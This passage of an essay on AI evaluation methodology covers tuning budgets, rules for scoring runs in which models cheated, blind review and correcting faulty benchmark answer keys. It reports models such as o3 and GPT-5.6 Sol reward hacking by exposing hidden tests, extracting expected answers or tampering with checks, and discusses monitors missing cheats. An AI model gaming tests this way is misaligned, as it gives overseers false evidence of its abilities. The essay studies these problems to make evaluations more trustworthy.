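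ARC Prize's policy also caps the cost of any run on the hidden tasks at $10,000. All twelve of the GPT-6 Astra runs cost more than that, from about $17,000 to nearly $50,000, and ARC Prize's report on them doesn't mention the cap. There may be a good reason for this, such as the cap having been written for cheaper tests. The runs still deviated from a published budget, and readers can detect this only because ARC Prize published the costs.

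Developers often know best how to set up their own models. OpenAI advises evaluators on how to get the strongest performance and asks them to run at least a baseline test in Codex, which helps them avoid underestimating a model through carelessness. But a developer may prefer a low score on a test of dangerous abilities, so the evaluator should treat the recommended setup as a starting point and look for better ones. An evaluator comparing several companies' models should also ask all of them for advice, with the same deadline and before any of them has seen a score.

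Otherwise, the model whose setup people have worked on most will have an advantage. For example, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on the official ARC-AGI-3 test, but Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports a nearly perfect score with the company's own agent software. The two scores may not be comparable, because outsiders can normally test only on ARC-AGI-3's public games, where they can also tune their setups. But if even half of the difference is real, a ranking could depend on how much work people had put into each model's setup.

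### What to register

The preregistered rules for tuning should set a budget for staff days, the number of setups, and the tokens or money available for each setup. If the results will be used to compare models, the budget should apply to every model, including older ones whose scores the evaluator would otherwise reuse.

The search procedure should specify the setups staff will try first, the development tasks, the number of runs on each, and how staff will choose the final setup. Staff can still invent new prompts as long as they stay within the budget and don't look at the test tasks. If they think of a better setup after the main runs, they can try it and report the result as exploratory, but the original score should remain the headline result.

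A stopping rule can fix the number of runs. An evaluator that wants to be able to stop early can specify in advance when it will check the results and require stronger evidence to stop at those early checks, as clinical trials with planned interim analyses do. It can also register two or three token limits and report the score at each, so that nobody has to decide afterwards whether the model had enough tokens.

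Finally, the evaluator should promise to list every setup it tried, including those it abandoned after a few tasks, with the development score for each. If the evaluator writes only that staff "optimised the prompt", readers can't tell whether they made two attempts or two hundred. With the full list, readers can estimate how much of the winning setup's lead on the development tasks came from luck, and developers can point out any obvious setup that the evaluator missed.

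## Scoring runs in which the model cheated

Software does most of the scoring in an evaluation, but it checks only the answer, so a model that finds the answer in a stray file gets the same score as one that works it out. The evaluator therefore needs a rule for scoring runs in which the model cheated. The choice of rule made a modest difference to METR's estimates until recently, but it determined the result for GPT-5.6 Sol.

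### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR published its results for GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had run in the same standard agent software. Its definition of cheating covers exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that a task disallows. For example, the model exposed the hidden tests in one task and extracted the expected answer in another.

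METR calculated the 50% time horizon under three rules:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

The estimates differ so much partly because a large, though not enormous, change in scores on long tasks can multiply the time horizon by 24. With the formula given earlier and a slope of 0.6, a model with a horizon of 11.3 hours should pass about 45% of its attempts at 16-hour tasks, and a model with a horizon of 270 hours should pass about 84%. These percentages are only illustrative, because METR refits the slope each time. Few tasks determine the scores on long tasks, since only 31 of the suite's 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, as METR (2026) reported when it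 enlarged the suite in January.

Dropping the runs left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

METR considered none of the three figures robust, but it concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, would not enable fully automated AI research, and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. METR based these conclusions on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

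This evidence is limited because the developer supplied the scores and a past trend can't show whether a new model has departed from it. But METR was only trying to rule out a very large jump, which takes much less precision than estimating a time horizon. Transformer described the 11.3-hour figure as roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, a ranking that requires the precision METR said it lacked.

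### How METR's rule developed

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) deals mainly with OpenAI's o3. METR detected cheating in 0.7% of runs by an early version of o3 on HCAST, its main collection of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, cheating was more than 43 times as common, and on one task o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR says in a footnote that it regularly checks for successful cheats and excludes them from its reported results. "Exclude" could mean marking the run as a failure or leaving it out. GPT-5.6 Sol later had a time horizon of 11.3 hours under the first rule and 71 hours under the second.

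METR used an AI model to review the reasoning of GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. The reviewing model detected "many cases of the model cheating", according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

By November 2025, when METR reported on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, it had an explicit rule that staff would mark a run as a failure by hand if unambiguous cheating had made it look successful. Staff ran an automated monitor over 385 runs, read the 27 it flagged, and decided that 14 were real cheats. These were about 4% of the runs, but marking them as failures cut the model's time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. METR published both figures and said that the difference would not change its conclusions about risk.

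In January 2026, METR also revised or removed some tasks because they were easy to cheat on. This reduces the number of runs that need a ruling, but only for loopholes staff already know about.

METR added GPT-5.4 to its public chart in April. In *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, Smith puts the model's time horizon at 5.7 hours under the standard rule and 13 hours when cheating counts as success. The article is labeled "AI-Generated", so these figures deserve less trust than METR's own.

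| Model | Cheating as failure | Cheating as success | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2.75 hours | 3.8 hours | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 13 hours | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 hours | More than 270 hours | About 24 or more |

The growing ratio doesn't prove that cheating grew at the same rate, because each model was also closer than the last to the limit of METR's task suite, where a few scores on long tasks can change the estimate a lot. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), has a separate section on robustness checks and adds an appendix of time horizon diagnostics. Its full title says that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

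### The same 80 runs under each rule

The effect of each rule is easier to see in a simple success rate than in the curve. Suppose a model makes 80 runs, of which 30 succeed honestly, 30 fail honestly and 20 pass by cheating.

The success rate is 37.5% (30/80) if cheating counts as failure, 62.5% (50/80) if it counts as success, and 50% (30/60) if the cheated runs are dropped. An evaluator with a 50% threshold could therefore place the model below, above or exactly at the threshold.

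These figures assume that reviewers caught every cheat. If 5 of the 30 "honest" successes were cheats that nobody noticed, the correct rate is 25/80, or 31.25%, when cheating counts as failure, and 25/55, or about 45%, when cheating runs are dropped. Reviewers can also be too strict. If 4 of the 20 supposed cheats were legitimate solutions and reviewers missed no cheats, the correct rate with cheating as failure is 34/80, or 42.5%.

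Counting cheating as success gives 62.5% in every case, because no one has to judge the transcripts. This rule is the easiest to apply consistently, but it is a poor measure of whether the model can do the work.

### Deciding what the number should mean

Clinical trials have a similar problem. Suppose a team is testing a painkiller, and some patients also take a second painkiller because the first isn't helping. Their final pain scores are real, but it isn't obvious how to judge the tested drug from them. The team could use the scores anyway, count those patients as treatment failures, or try to estimate how much pain they would have had without the second painkiller.

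ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), better known as E9(R1), tells researchers to make this choice before they design the trial. ICH is the international council through which drug regulators and companies agree on technical standards. The guideline defines "intercurrent events" as things that happen after treatment starts and affect what a measurement means or whether it exists, such as stopping the drug, taking another one, or dying. The researchers' estimand, or target quantity, has to specify how they will handle each kind of event, as well as the treatments, the patients, the outcome for each patient and the figure that summarises the outcomes.

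ICH lists five strategies, and *Why estimands are needed to define treatment effects in clinical trials* summarises which values each one uses. ICH wrote its guideline for trials that compare treatments, and most AI evaluations have no comparison group, so applying the strategies to cheating is only an analogy. The closest equivalents are:

| Strategy | For a patient who has the event, the trial uses | For a run with cheating, the evaluator would | Question answered |
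|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | The actual result | Keep the software's mark | How often does the model's work pass the checks? |
| Composite | A result that takes the event into account, such as "failure" | Mark the run as a failure | How often does the model finish the task within the rules? |
| Hypothetical | The result the patient would have had without the event | Close the loophole and test again | How often would the model succeed if it could not cheat? |
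| While on treatment | Results up to the event | Mark only the work done before the cheating | How far does the model get honestly? |
| Principal stratum | No result: the trial covers only patients who would never have the event | Use only tasks on which the model would never cheat | How well does the model do where it has no tendency to cheat? |

METR's standard rule is a composite strategy. In ICH's example, a patient stops taking a drug because of its side effects, and the trial may count the treatment as unsuccessful. The same reasoning suits a company that wants to know how much of its programming it can hand to a model, because a program that passes the tests only by cheating is useless to the company.

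The composite strategy is less suitable for deciding whether a model is dangerous. A model that steals the answer to a 12-hour task might also have been able to solve it, and marking the run as a failure hides that possibility. In a hacking test, breaking into the scoring system may itself be evidence of hacking ability.

The hypothetical strategy comes closest to measuring what most people mean by a model's ability, but ICH requires researchers to describe the imagined situation precisely. "If the model had not cheated" could mean that the loophole was closed, that the instructions clearly forbade using it, or that the developer had trained the model to be more honest. The model might score differently in each case.

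Scoring only the work a model did before it cheated rarely suits a pass-or-fail task, because an unfinished program usually fails. But if a model solves the task properly and then tampers with the tests to make sure it passes, the evaluator can score the version from before the tampering.

ICH also distinguishes these events from missing data. If a server fails halfway through a run, there is no result, and the evaluator can reasonably start again. When the model cheats, the run still produces a result, but it is hard to interpret. An evaluator that treats cheating as a technical fault and restarts the run without disclosing it gives the model another chance and removes the evidence that it cheated.

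The framework also clarifies how to read METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol. ICH reserves the term "sensitivity analysis" for checks that keep the same estimand and vary the assumptions behind the estimate. Under that definition, 11.3 hours and 270 hours are estimates of different quantities, so it would be wrong to treat them as low and high estimates of the same one. An evaluator could test the sensitivity of the 11.3-hour figure by still counting cheating as failure but calculating the figure with and without the doubtful cases.

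An evaluator can name its estimand and still choose a poor one. Some trial statisticians complain that since ICH published the guideline, too many trials have chosen strategies that leave out information from patients who had an intercurrent event. An evaluator could make the same mistake by announcing in advance that it will drop every run in which the model cheated.

### What dropping runs assumes

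Dropping cheated runs neither rewards nor punishes the model, but anyone who then reads the result as a measure of ability is assuming that, without cheating, the model would have done as well on those runs as it did on the others.

In the 80-run example, let q be the fraction of the 20 cheated runs that the model would have passed if it could not cheat. Its success rate without cheating would then be

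(30 + 20q)/80

which is 37.5% if q is 0 and 62.5% if q is 1. Provided that reviewers have identified the cheats correctly, the true figure must lie between these limits. Dropping the runs gives 50%, which is right only if q is one half, the same as the success rate in the 60 honest runs.

That would be a coincidence if the model cheats mostly on hard tasks. Suppose 40 of the runs were on short tasks, with 26 honest successes and 14 honest failures. The other 40 were on long tasks, with 4 honest successes, 16 honest failures and all 20 cheats. The model passed a fifth of its honest attempts at long tasks. If it would also have passed a fifth of the runs in which it cheated, q is 0.2 and the overall rate is 42.5%. Even that rate could be too high, because a model may be most likely to cheat when it is stuck.

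Researchers running a clinical trial may legitimately want to study the patients who would tolerate a drug, but ICH warns against doing this by selecting the patients who stayed on it. Those patients may differ from the ones who stayed on the comparison treatment, so the two groups are no longer comparable. Dropping the runs in which a model cheated can cause a similar problem. If one model cheats on most of the long tasks and another never cheats, the cheating model is left with an easier test.

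Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, provide some evidence on what models can do when they cheat less. They tested 22 models on 23 public hacking challenges, in which the model must exploit a weakness to find hidden text. Each model attempted each challenge once under each of three prompts. The first gave no instruction about cheating, the second told the model to solve the challenge legitimately, and the third listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure.

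With no instruction about cheating, Claude Opus 4.8 cheated or tried to cheat on 15 of the 23 challenges and passed 11 of those. It passed the other 8 honestly. Its success rate was therefore 35% if cheating counts as failure, 83% if it counts as success, and 100% if the cheated runs are dropped. When the prompt told it to solve the challenges legitimately, it passed 20 of the 23 (87%) without cheating. METR's standard rule, which counts cheating as failure, would therefore have greatly understated the model's ability, and dropping the cheated runs would have overstated it.

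Other models changed less, and the results for any one model are noisy because it had only one attempt at each challenge. Opus 4.8 passed only 14 challenges when it received the stern warning. Across all 22 models with no instruction, the success rate was 26.1% if cheating counts as failure and 41.5% if it counts as success. Kouremetis's counts imply a rate of about 39% if the runs with cheating are dropped. Under the stern warning, the models passed about 34% of the challenges without cheating. This suggests that they could have solved some of the challenges they cheated on, but probably a smaller share than of the challenges they attempted honestly.

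Evaluators who want to know what a model can do without cheating should therefore, where possible, close the loophole and repeat every attempt at the affected task, including the honest ones. If a model tends to cheat when an attempt is going badly, repeating only the cheated attempts would replace its worst attempts with average ones and inflate the score. Evaluators can specify this procedure in a plan beforehand, along with a deadline after which they will report the limits instead.

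### What the rule leaves open

An evaluator can preregister that cheating counts as failure, but its staff must still decide which runs involved cheating. METR found several hard-to-classify cases when it evaluated o3. One task asked models to write software that solves programming problems, and the agent often wrongly assumed it had access to the answers and wrote code to read them. METR counted this as cheating because the model might have learned to do this in training, but it conceded that trying to read nonexistent answers isn't clearly cheating. Another task allowed only a small set of programming operations, and models often used forbidden ones. METR could not tell whether they were breaking the rule to score higher or had forgotten it, so it left that task out of its count of o3's cheating.

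Evaluators often don't need to know the model's motive to score a run. If the solution uses a forbidden operation, the model hasn't completed the task as written, whether it cheated or forgot the rule. Motive matters more when an evaluator is studying the model's honesty. Judging motive separately from the score would let reviewers agree on the score even when they disagree about motive.

Evaluators must also decide whether an attempt to cheat is enough to fail a run. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR counted cheating as a failure only when it made the attempt look successful. Kouremetis and colleagues label a pass as cheated if the transcript contains any sign of cheating. If a model searches for a published solution, finds nothing useful and then solves the challenge itself, their rule disqualifies the run, while METR's would probably count it as a success. In the 80-run example,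 if 6 of the 20 cheated runs were like this, the success rate would be 45% under the narrower rule and 37.5% under the broader one.

#### Finding the cheats

METR reports that its monitor for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max caught 95% of the cheats in a test set. Those cheats came from other models and were already known, so the monitor may do worse on new kinds of cheating.

METR used two methods to detect cheating by o3, and compared them on older runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Checking for suspiciously high scores found three cases of cheating, and an AI monitor found four. Both methods found two of the same cases, so METR knew of five in total. Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate how many animals they have missed. If the methods worked independently, the estimated total would be 3 × 4/2, or 6, which implies one undetected case. The numbers are tiny, and blatant cheating is easier for both methods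 to find, so the real total could well be higher. METR warned that it might have significantly underestimated the amount of cheating.

Cheating is harder to detect in long transcripts. Kouremetis and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 check every transcript for cheating and found that it missed more in those with over 100 messages. The average transcript had about 111. They added a program that searched for suspicious commands. When the program and Claude disagreed, they asked Claude to reconsider, and they sent any remaining disagreements to a person.

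Evaluators can estimate how much cheating their monitors miss by having people read a random sample of the successful runs that no monitor flagged. Suppose reviewers read 60 of these runs and find no cheating. If 5% of such runs were cheats, the chance of finding none would be 0.95^60, or less than 5%, so the true share is probably lower. This estimate depends on the reviewers recognising cheats, which METR says can require familiarity with the task and careful reading of the code. METR also says that it might lose confidence in its manual reviews in the future.

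Better detection also makes models harder to compare. METR (2026) reported in February that it had improved its automated monitors. If a new monitor catches cheating that the old one missed, new models will lose marks that older models kept, even though the written rule hasn't changed. Evaluators can avoid this by running the new monitor on the stored transcripts of older models. They should also check every run of every model for cheating in the same way. Looking first at unusually high scores, as METR did for some of o3's tasks, catches cheating efficiently but puts surprisingly good results under more scrutiny than disappointing ones.

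A fall in detected cheating isn't necessarily good news. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would have noticed any worse behaviour. METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

#### Ambiguous instructions

It is unfair to penalise a model for breaking a rule it was never given. In the version of Kouremetis's study with no instruction about cheating, models had unrestricted web search. The researchers still counted looking up a published solution as cheating, but not looking up a general technique. This distinction makes sense for measuring hacking ability, but it is harder to justify as a judgment about the model's behaviour, because a human professional with web access might also look for an existing solution.

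METR thinks the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often models cheat. OpenAI's explanation for GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour, which Transformer quotes, includes "interpreting user instructions too permissively". But unclear wording can't explain all of the cheating. METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its cheating plans followed the user's intentions, and o3 answered "no" every time. People who attempted METR's tasks had a financial incentive to score well, and METR knows of only one who cheated in the way the models did. However, people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, which METR occasionally saw.

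Telling models not to cheat has had mixed results. METR added four different instructions to one of o3's tasks and ran each version 20 times. Asking o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and it still cheated in most runs. In Kouremetis's study a year later, models cheated or tried to in 33.0% of runs with no instruction, 18.6% with a plain instruction not to cheat and 8.5% with a stern warning. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the studies used different models and tasks, and METR tested only one task, on which o3 was already very prone to cheat.

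Even under the stern warning, eight of Kouremetis's 22 models passed at least one challenge by cheating. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards looking for answers in the test environment. Evaluators should include clear instructions, which take little effort to write and make a later ruling easier to defend. They should settle the wording before the main runs, because adding a warning halfway through changes the test setup.

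#### New exploits

No list of forbidden actions will be complete, but METR's general definition of cheating let staff rule on GPT-5.6 Sol's tricks without having predicted them. A general definition also gives reviewers more room to disagree. An evaluator can register a general definition with a list of examples, then add each new type of case to the list with the reason for the decision.

When staff discover a new exploit late in testing, they should search the earlier runs for it. Otherwise they could pass an early run and fail a later one for the same behaviour. They may find that the exploit worked only because the task was faulty, in which case they also have to decide whether to repair or remove the task.

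### Judging transcripts blind

Many large clinical trials have also had to classify doubtful cases fairly. A hospital may report that a patient had a heart attack when the evidence is unclear, so the trial sends the case to an outcome committee, usually a group of independent specialists. Staff first assemble the scans, blood tests and doctors' notes and remove anything that would reveal which treatment the patient received. Two specialists typically judge the case separately, using definitions the trial team wrote in advance. If they disagree, a third specialist or the whole committee decides.

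The specialists may still make mistakes, but they can't systematically favour the drug, because they don't know who received it. AI evaluators could copy most of this arrangement. METR already has several people review each suspicious run, so the main change would be to limit what the reviewers know.

It is fairly easy to hide from reviewers how their decisions affect the final result, because they can judge runs before anyone calculates the time horizon. They may still guess which decisions matter most. A reviewer who sees that a model passed a task that takes people 20 hours will know that changing the mark to a failure would lower the estimate. Staff could remove the task's estimated length from the file, but a reviewer with enough expertise to spot subtle cheating will usually recognise a long task.

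Hiding which model produced a transcript is harder. Staff can delete names and standardise the format, but models have recognisable habits. METR described o3's private reasoning as terse and often not in complete sentences. It also found odd phrases in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's reasoning, such as "code illusions", that resembled some it had seen from GPT-5. Removing the reasoning would disguise the model better, but reviewers would lose some of the best evidence of cheating, since models often describe there what they are doing.

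An evaluator could add runs by older models to each batch of transcripts, so that reviewers have less reason to assume that every transcript came from the new model. Including some known cheats and some unusual but honest solutions would let the evaluator measure how often reviewers judge those cases correctly. Reviewers could also guess which model wrote each transcript. If they guess much better than chance, the evaluator should report that the blinding failed.

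Using an AI judge doesn't necessarily remove bias. In Kouremetis and colleagues' study, the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, assessed six Claude models, including itself, and had the second-lowest cheating rate of the 22 models. That rate could easily be accurate, since the team's other checks would have caught some biased verdicts and the other five Claude models all had rates above the 22-model average. Still, an evaluator can remove the doubt by using a judge from a different developer, or several judges from different developers.

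Blind review by two people would be manageable for a model that rarely cheats. Staff had only 27 flagged runs to review for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and two people could read those separately in a reasonable time. A model that cheats as much as GPT-5.6 Sol would produce many more, and each decision matters most for such a model. If there isn't time to review every run this way, the evaluator could reserve blind review for the doubtful cases on long tasks. It would have to choose those cases by a rule set in advance, because otherwise the choice could depend on the score.

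## Correcting answer keys and faulty tasks after the results are in

An evaluator's answer key can be wrong, and staff often discover this only when a strong model disagrees with it and turns out to be right. Correcting a key involves less judgment than deciding how to treat a run with cheating, because an expert can usually work out the correct answer. But evaluators still choose which answers to check, how to repair a bad question and which models to regrade, and they usually make these choices after seeing the scores.

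### When the model turns out to be right

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, with problems and answers written by specialists. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web access, at first appeared to fail several problems, including one that no model solved. When the team re-examined the others with the experts, they found a subtle error in the expert's solution to each one. Astra's answers were right once the experts had corrected these errors, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

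Chandra and colleagues say only that "several" solutions were corrected. Each was worth two percentage points, so four corrections would have raised Astra's score from 90% to 98%.

The team describes re-examining only answers it had first marked wrong, which could miss wrong answers marked as correct. This is less of a problem here than in most tests because the answers are numbers that are hard to guess. A model would match an error in the answer key only by making the same mistake as the expert. This could still happen, since some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their problems.

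The team changed the key for two other problems after the final runs, when an automated check showed that the questions did not specify some conventions. The revised key accepts the conventions the tested models used. Astra got credit for both problems, and without them its score would have been 94%. A later model that uses a different but equally reasonable convention could lose marks unless someone revises the key again.

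When several models give the same answer and it differs from the key, the key is even more suspect. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports on a study by Liang Yue and Eric Vance, who ran 12 models on 5,406 questions from MMLU, an older multiple-choice test. They found 63 wrong keys among 69 disputed questions, and the models' shared answer was correct in 61 of the cases they resolved. But this method can't detect a wrong key that every model reproduces, perhaps because the key was in their training data.

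### Checking only the disagreements

For example, a test might have 200 questions, 10 of which have wrong keys. A new model answers 160 questions correctly, including eight of the 10 faulty ones, but those eight are marked wrong. On the other two faulty questions, it gains a mark by giving the same wrong answer as the key on one, and gives a different wrong answer on the other. Its score before the keys are corrected is 160 − 8 + 1 = 153.

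Staff then review the 47 answers that differ from the key and restore the eight lost marks. The score rises to 161, which is one too high, because one wrong answer matched an error in the key and nobody reviewed it.

An older model got 120 questions right but scored 115, because it lost six marks and gained one on the faulty questions. The gap between the models now depends on what the staff do:

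| Marking | New model | Older model | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 160 | 120 | 20 |
| Original keys | 153 | 115 | 19 |
| New model's disagreements reviewed, older model left alone | 161 | 115 | 23 |
| Keys corrected from that review, both models marked again | 161 | 119 to 121 | 20 to 21 |

Correcting only the new model's score makes its comparison with the older model less accurate than leaving every error in place. Regrading both models' answers removes most of the bias. The answer key is still wrong for one question, and the older model's score depends on how it answered that question.

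More generally, let f be the share of questions with wrong keys, a the model's accuracy on them, and m the chance that a wrong answer to one of them matches the key. The original keys understate the model's score by

f(a − (1 − a)m)

and a review of the disagreements alone leaves it overstated by f(1 − a)m. For the new model, f is 0.05, a is 0.8 and m is 0.5, which gives 3.5 and 0.5 percentage points, or seven questions and one.

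If m, the chance that an incorrect answer matches a wrong key, is the same for both models, wrong keys lower the stronger model's score more, so leaving them uncorrected makes the gap between the models look smaller than it is. The value of m depends on the kind of question. It is near zero for the numerical answers in *TheoPhysEval*, but on a four-option multiple-choice question, a model that picks at random among the incorrect options will match a wrong key a third of the time.

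### What this does to real scores

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, audited six physics benchmarks. For four of the benchmarks, they reviewed only the 250 questions, out of 502, on which the original grader had rejected GPT-5.6 Sol's answer. The model was at fault in 12 of the 250. In 143 cases the question or the reference answer was faulty, and in the other 95 the grader had rejected a correct answer. One grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had (√6/18)P, an equal expression.

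The team then removed the faulty questions and tested the models again. On the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in dozens of subjects, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%.

Some of that increase probably comes from how the team chose the questions. It removed 86 of the 202 questions, and GPT-5.6 Sol's answers to all 86 had been marked wrong in the audit run. Of the 116 that remained, the original grader had already accepted the model's answers to 104, and nobody checked the keys for those. The new set favours GPT-5.6 Sol because its results determined which questions the team reviewed. Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that the scores before and after cover different questions. They add that the model had often solved the removed questions correctly, so the team had not simply deleted the ones the model found hard.

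For CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions on condensed matter theory, experts instead reviewed every question, regardless of what the model had answered. They found faults in 30, repaired 29 and removed one. GPT-5.6 Sol's score still rose from 61.0% to 87.2%, so the faulty questions had lowered it considerably.

The comparisons between models are less secure. On the four benchmarks where the team reviewed only rejected answers, GPT-5.6 Sol gained on Gemini 3.1 Pro every time and on Claude Fable 5 three times. Its lead over Gemini on the Humanity's Last Exam questions grew from 6 to 14 points. On CMT-Benchmark, its lead over both models shrank. Selective review would produce this pattern, but better marking could also have revealed a real advantage. On a sixth benchmark, CritPt, experts reviewed questions regardless of the model's answers and GPT-5.6 Sol's lead grew, but this doesn't help settle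 the matter because the earlier scores came from another organisation's tests.

### Three benchmarks after their audits

*Humanity's Last Exam* has had several question sets under one name. An early version had 3,000 questions, Scale Labs describes one with 2,700, and the latest version (2025) has 2,500. Outsiders found many of the errors. Ansari and colleagues cite a July 2025 audit in which the research organisation FutureHouse judged about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers likely to be wrong. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) later checked and revised the exam in *HLE-Verified*, and Ansari and colleagues report that scores rose substantially as a result. Ansari's team rescored six models, but only on the physics questions.

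The exam's makers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent evaluator, still used the original exam in its index of model intelligence in August, but its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now lists HLE-Diamond instead.

SWE-bench Verified uses hidden tests to check whether models can fix real bugs in open-source software. OpenAI created it in 2024 as a corrected version of an older benchmark, having three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and keeping 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a further audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model could not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the audited tasks had serious faults. The most common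 fault was tests that rejected correct solutions.

That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. The true number could be higher, because an audit of tasks that a model struggles with is unlikely to find tests that are too easy to pass. OpenAI also found that all the leading models it checked had been trained on some of the problems or solutions. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

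OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* retracts that recommendation and estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. This audit also looked for tests that let incomplete solutions pass, which engineers identified as the most common fault in 9.4% of the tasks. The best pass rate had reached 80.3%, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, the model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

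**FrontierMath** is a set of difficult, mostly secret mathematics problems run by Epoch AI, a research group. When mathematicians reviewed a random sample of the problems a second time, Epoch AI found errors in about 1 in 20. But in May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* disclosed that an AI-assisted review that year had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch AI released a second version in June. Its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that the group corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, which together make up 42% of the set.

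The two reviews may have used different definitions of an error, but the earlier reviewers probably missed most of the errors. The errors also weaken a conclusion in Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models*. Epoch had allowed for errors in 10% of the problems and judged that another 20% were probably too hard for the models of the time, but some of that 20% may have been faulty instead.

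Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reposts Epoch's announcement that it had added new scores for a selection of notable models and would add others later. Scores rose, but the rankings stayed broadly similar. The current version contains the 338 remaining problems, and Epoch has kept the old version's page online.

### A procedure for corrections

Evaluators can register the following steps before testing begins, even though they don't yet know which keys are wrong.

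1. **Freeze the version.** Staff finish marking every model with the original keys and save the questions, the grading software and all the answers. They then collect suspected errors and correct them together on a set date, so that surprising scores don't get extra scrutiny.

2. **Check agreements as well as disagreements.** If staff can't review every question, they can review those on which any of several models disagreed with the key, plus a random sample of the rest. As with undetected cheating, a clean sample limits the likely number of errors but can't rule them out. In the 200-question example, if reviewers checked 50 of the new model's 153 agreements and found nothing wrong, eight or more faulty keys would be unlikely, but a few could easily remain.

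3. **Hide which model gave the answer.** Reviewers should attempt the question first, then compare answers labelled only A and B, one of which is the key. For CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, Ansari and colleagues asked reviewers to outline their own approach before reading the reference solution. In the other four audits, reviewers saw the model's response and an AI-written preliminary review, which could have swayed them. Two people should judge each question. Where Ansari's team had two reviewers, they disagreed on 56 of 196 questions, and on 22 of those they disagreed about whether the model was at fault. A third reviewer settled these cases.

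4. **Rescore every model.** If only the key or the grader was wrong, staff can mark the saved answers again at almost no cost. If the question was wrong, the models have to attempt the corrected one. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records both kinds of correction in January 2026. Epoch marked old answers again for a problem with a faulty grader. For a problem with a faulty statement, it reran only models that had scored above 10%. That saved money and could hardly have mattered, since one problem out of 48 is worth about two points and the weaker models were unlikely to solve it. If a developer has withdrawn an older model, evaluators can leave the changed question out of comparisons with that model.

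5. **Publish the old and new scores together.** Each corrected set needs its own version number, because different people may correct the same benchmark differently. CritPt now has at least three revised versions. Ansari and colleagues kept 54 challenges, Anthropic made an internal version with 31 corrected problem statements, and Artificial Analysis uses a "hard subset" of a second version. A score on "corrected CritPt" could refer to any of them.

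Evaluators should also record who reported each error. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of the benchmark's problems, so it is better placed than its rivals to notice a wrong answer key that lowers its models' scores. A report from an interested party can still be correct, but the evaluator should look equally hard for errors that helped that party's models.

### When to leave an error in place

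A correction can wait if the error is small and affects every model about equally. With the original keys in the 200-question example, the gap between the models was 19 points instead of 20, which would rarely change a conclusion. Epoch also left some scores unchanged after correcting a public FrontierMath problem. Several models had given the right answer to the question as misstated, but Epoch uses its public problems only as illustrations.

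Leaving an error in place is worse when the score informs a decision. Suppose a developer must add safeguards to any model that scores 78% or more. With the faulty keys, the new model in the example scores 76.5%, so the developer doesn't have to add them, even though the model answered 80% of the questions correctly. An evaluator that knows the keys are wrong should report both scores and base its conclusion on the corrected one. If there isn't time for a full review, it can report the result as undetermined.

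Errors also matter more as models approach a perfect score. If 5% of the keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95%, and a model that has memorised the keys can score higher. Ansari and colleagues warn that developers who optimise for such a test may end up training their models to give wrong answers.

Some benchmarks would take too much work to correct. If an audit has found faults in a large share of the tasks and many of the solutions were in the models' training data, it may be better to retire the benchmark, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified. The evaluator should still publish what it found, because other people will keep quoting the old scores.

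### Tasks that are broken only for some models

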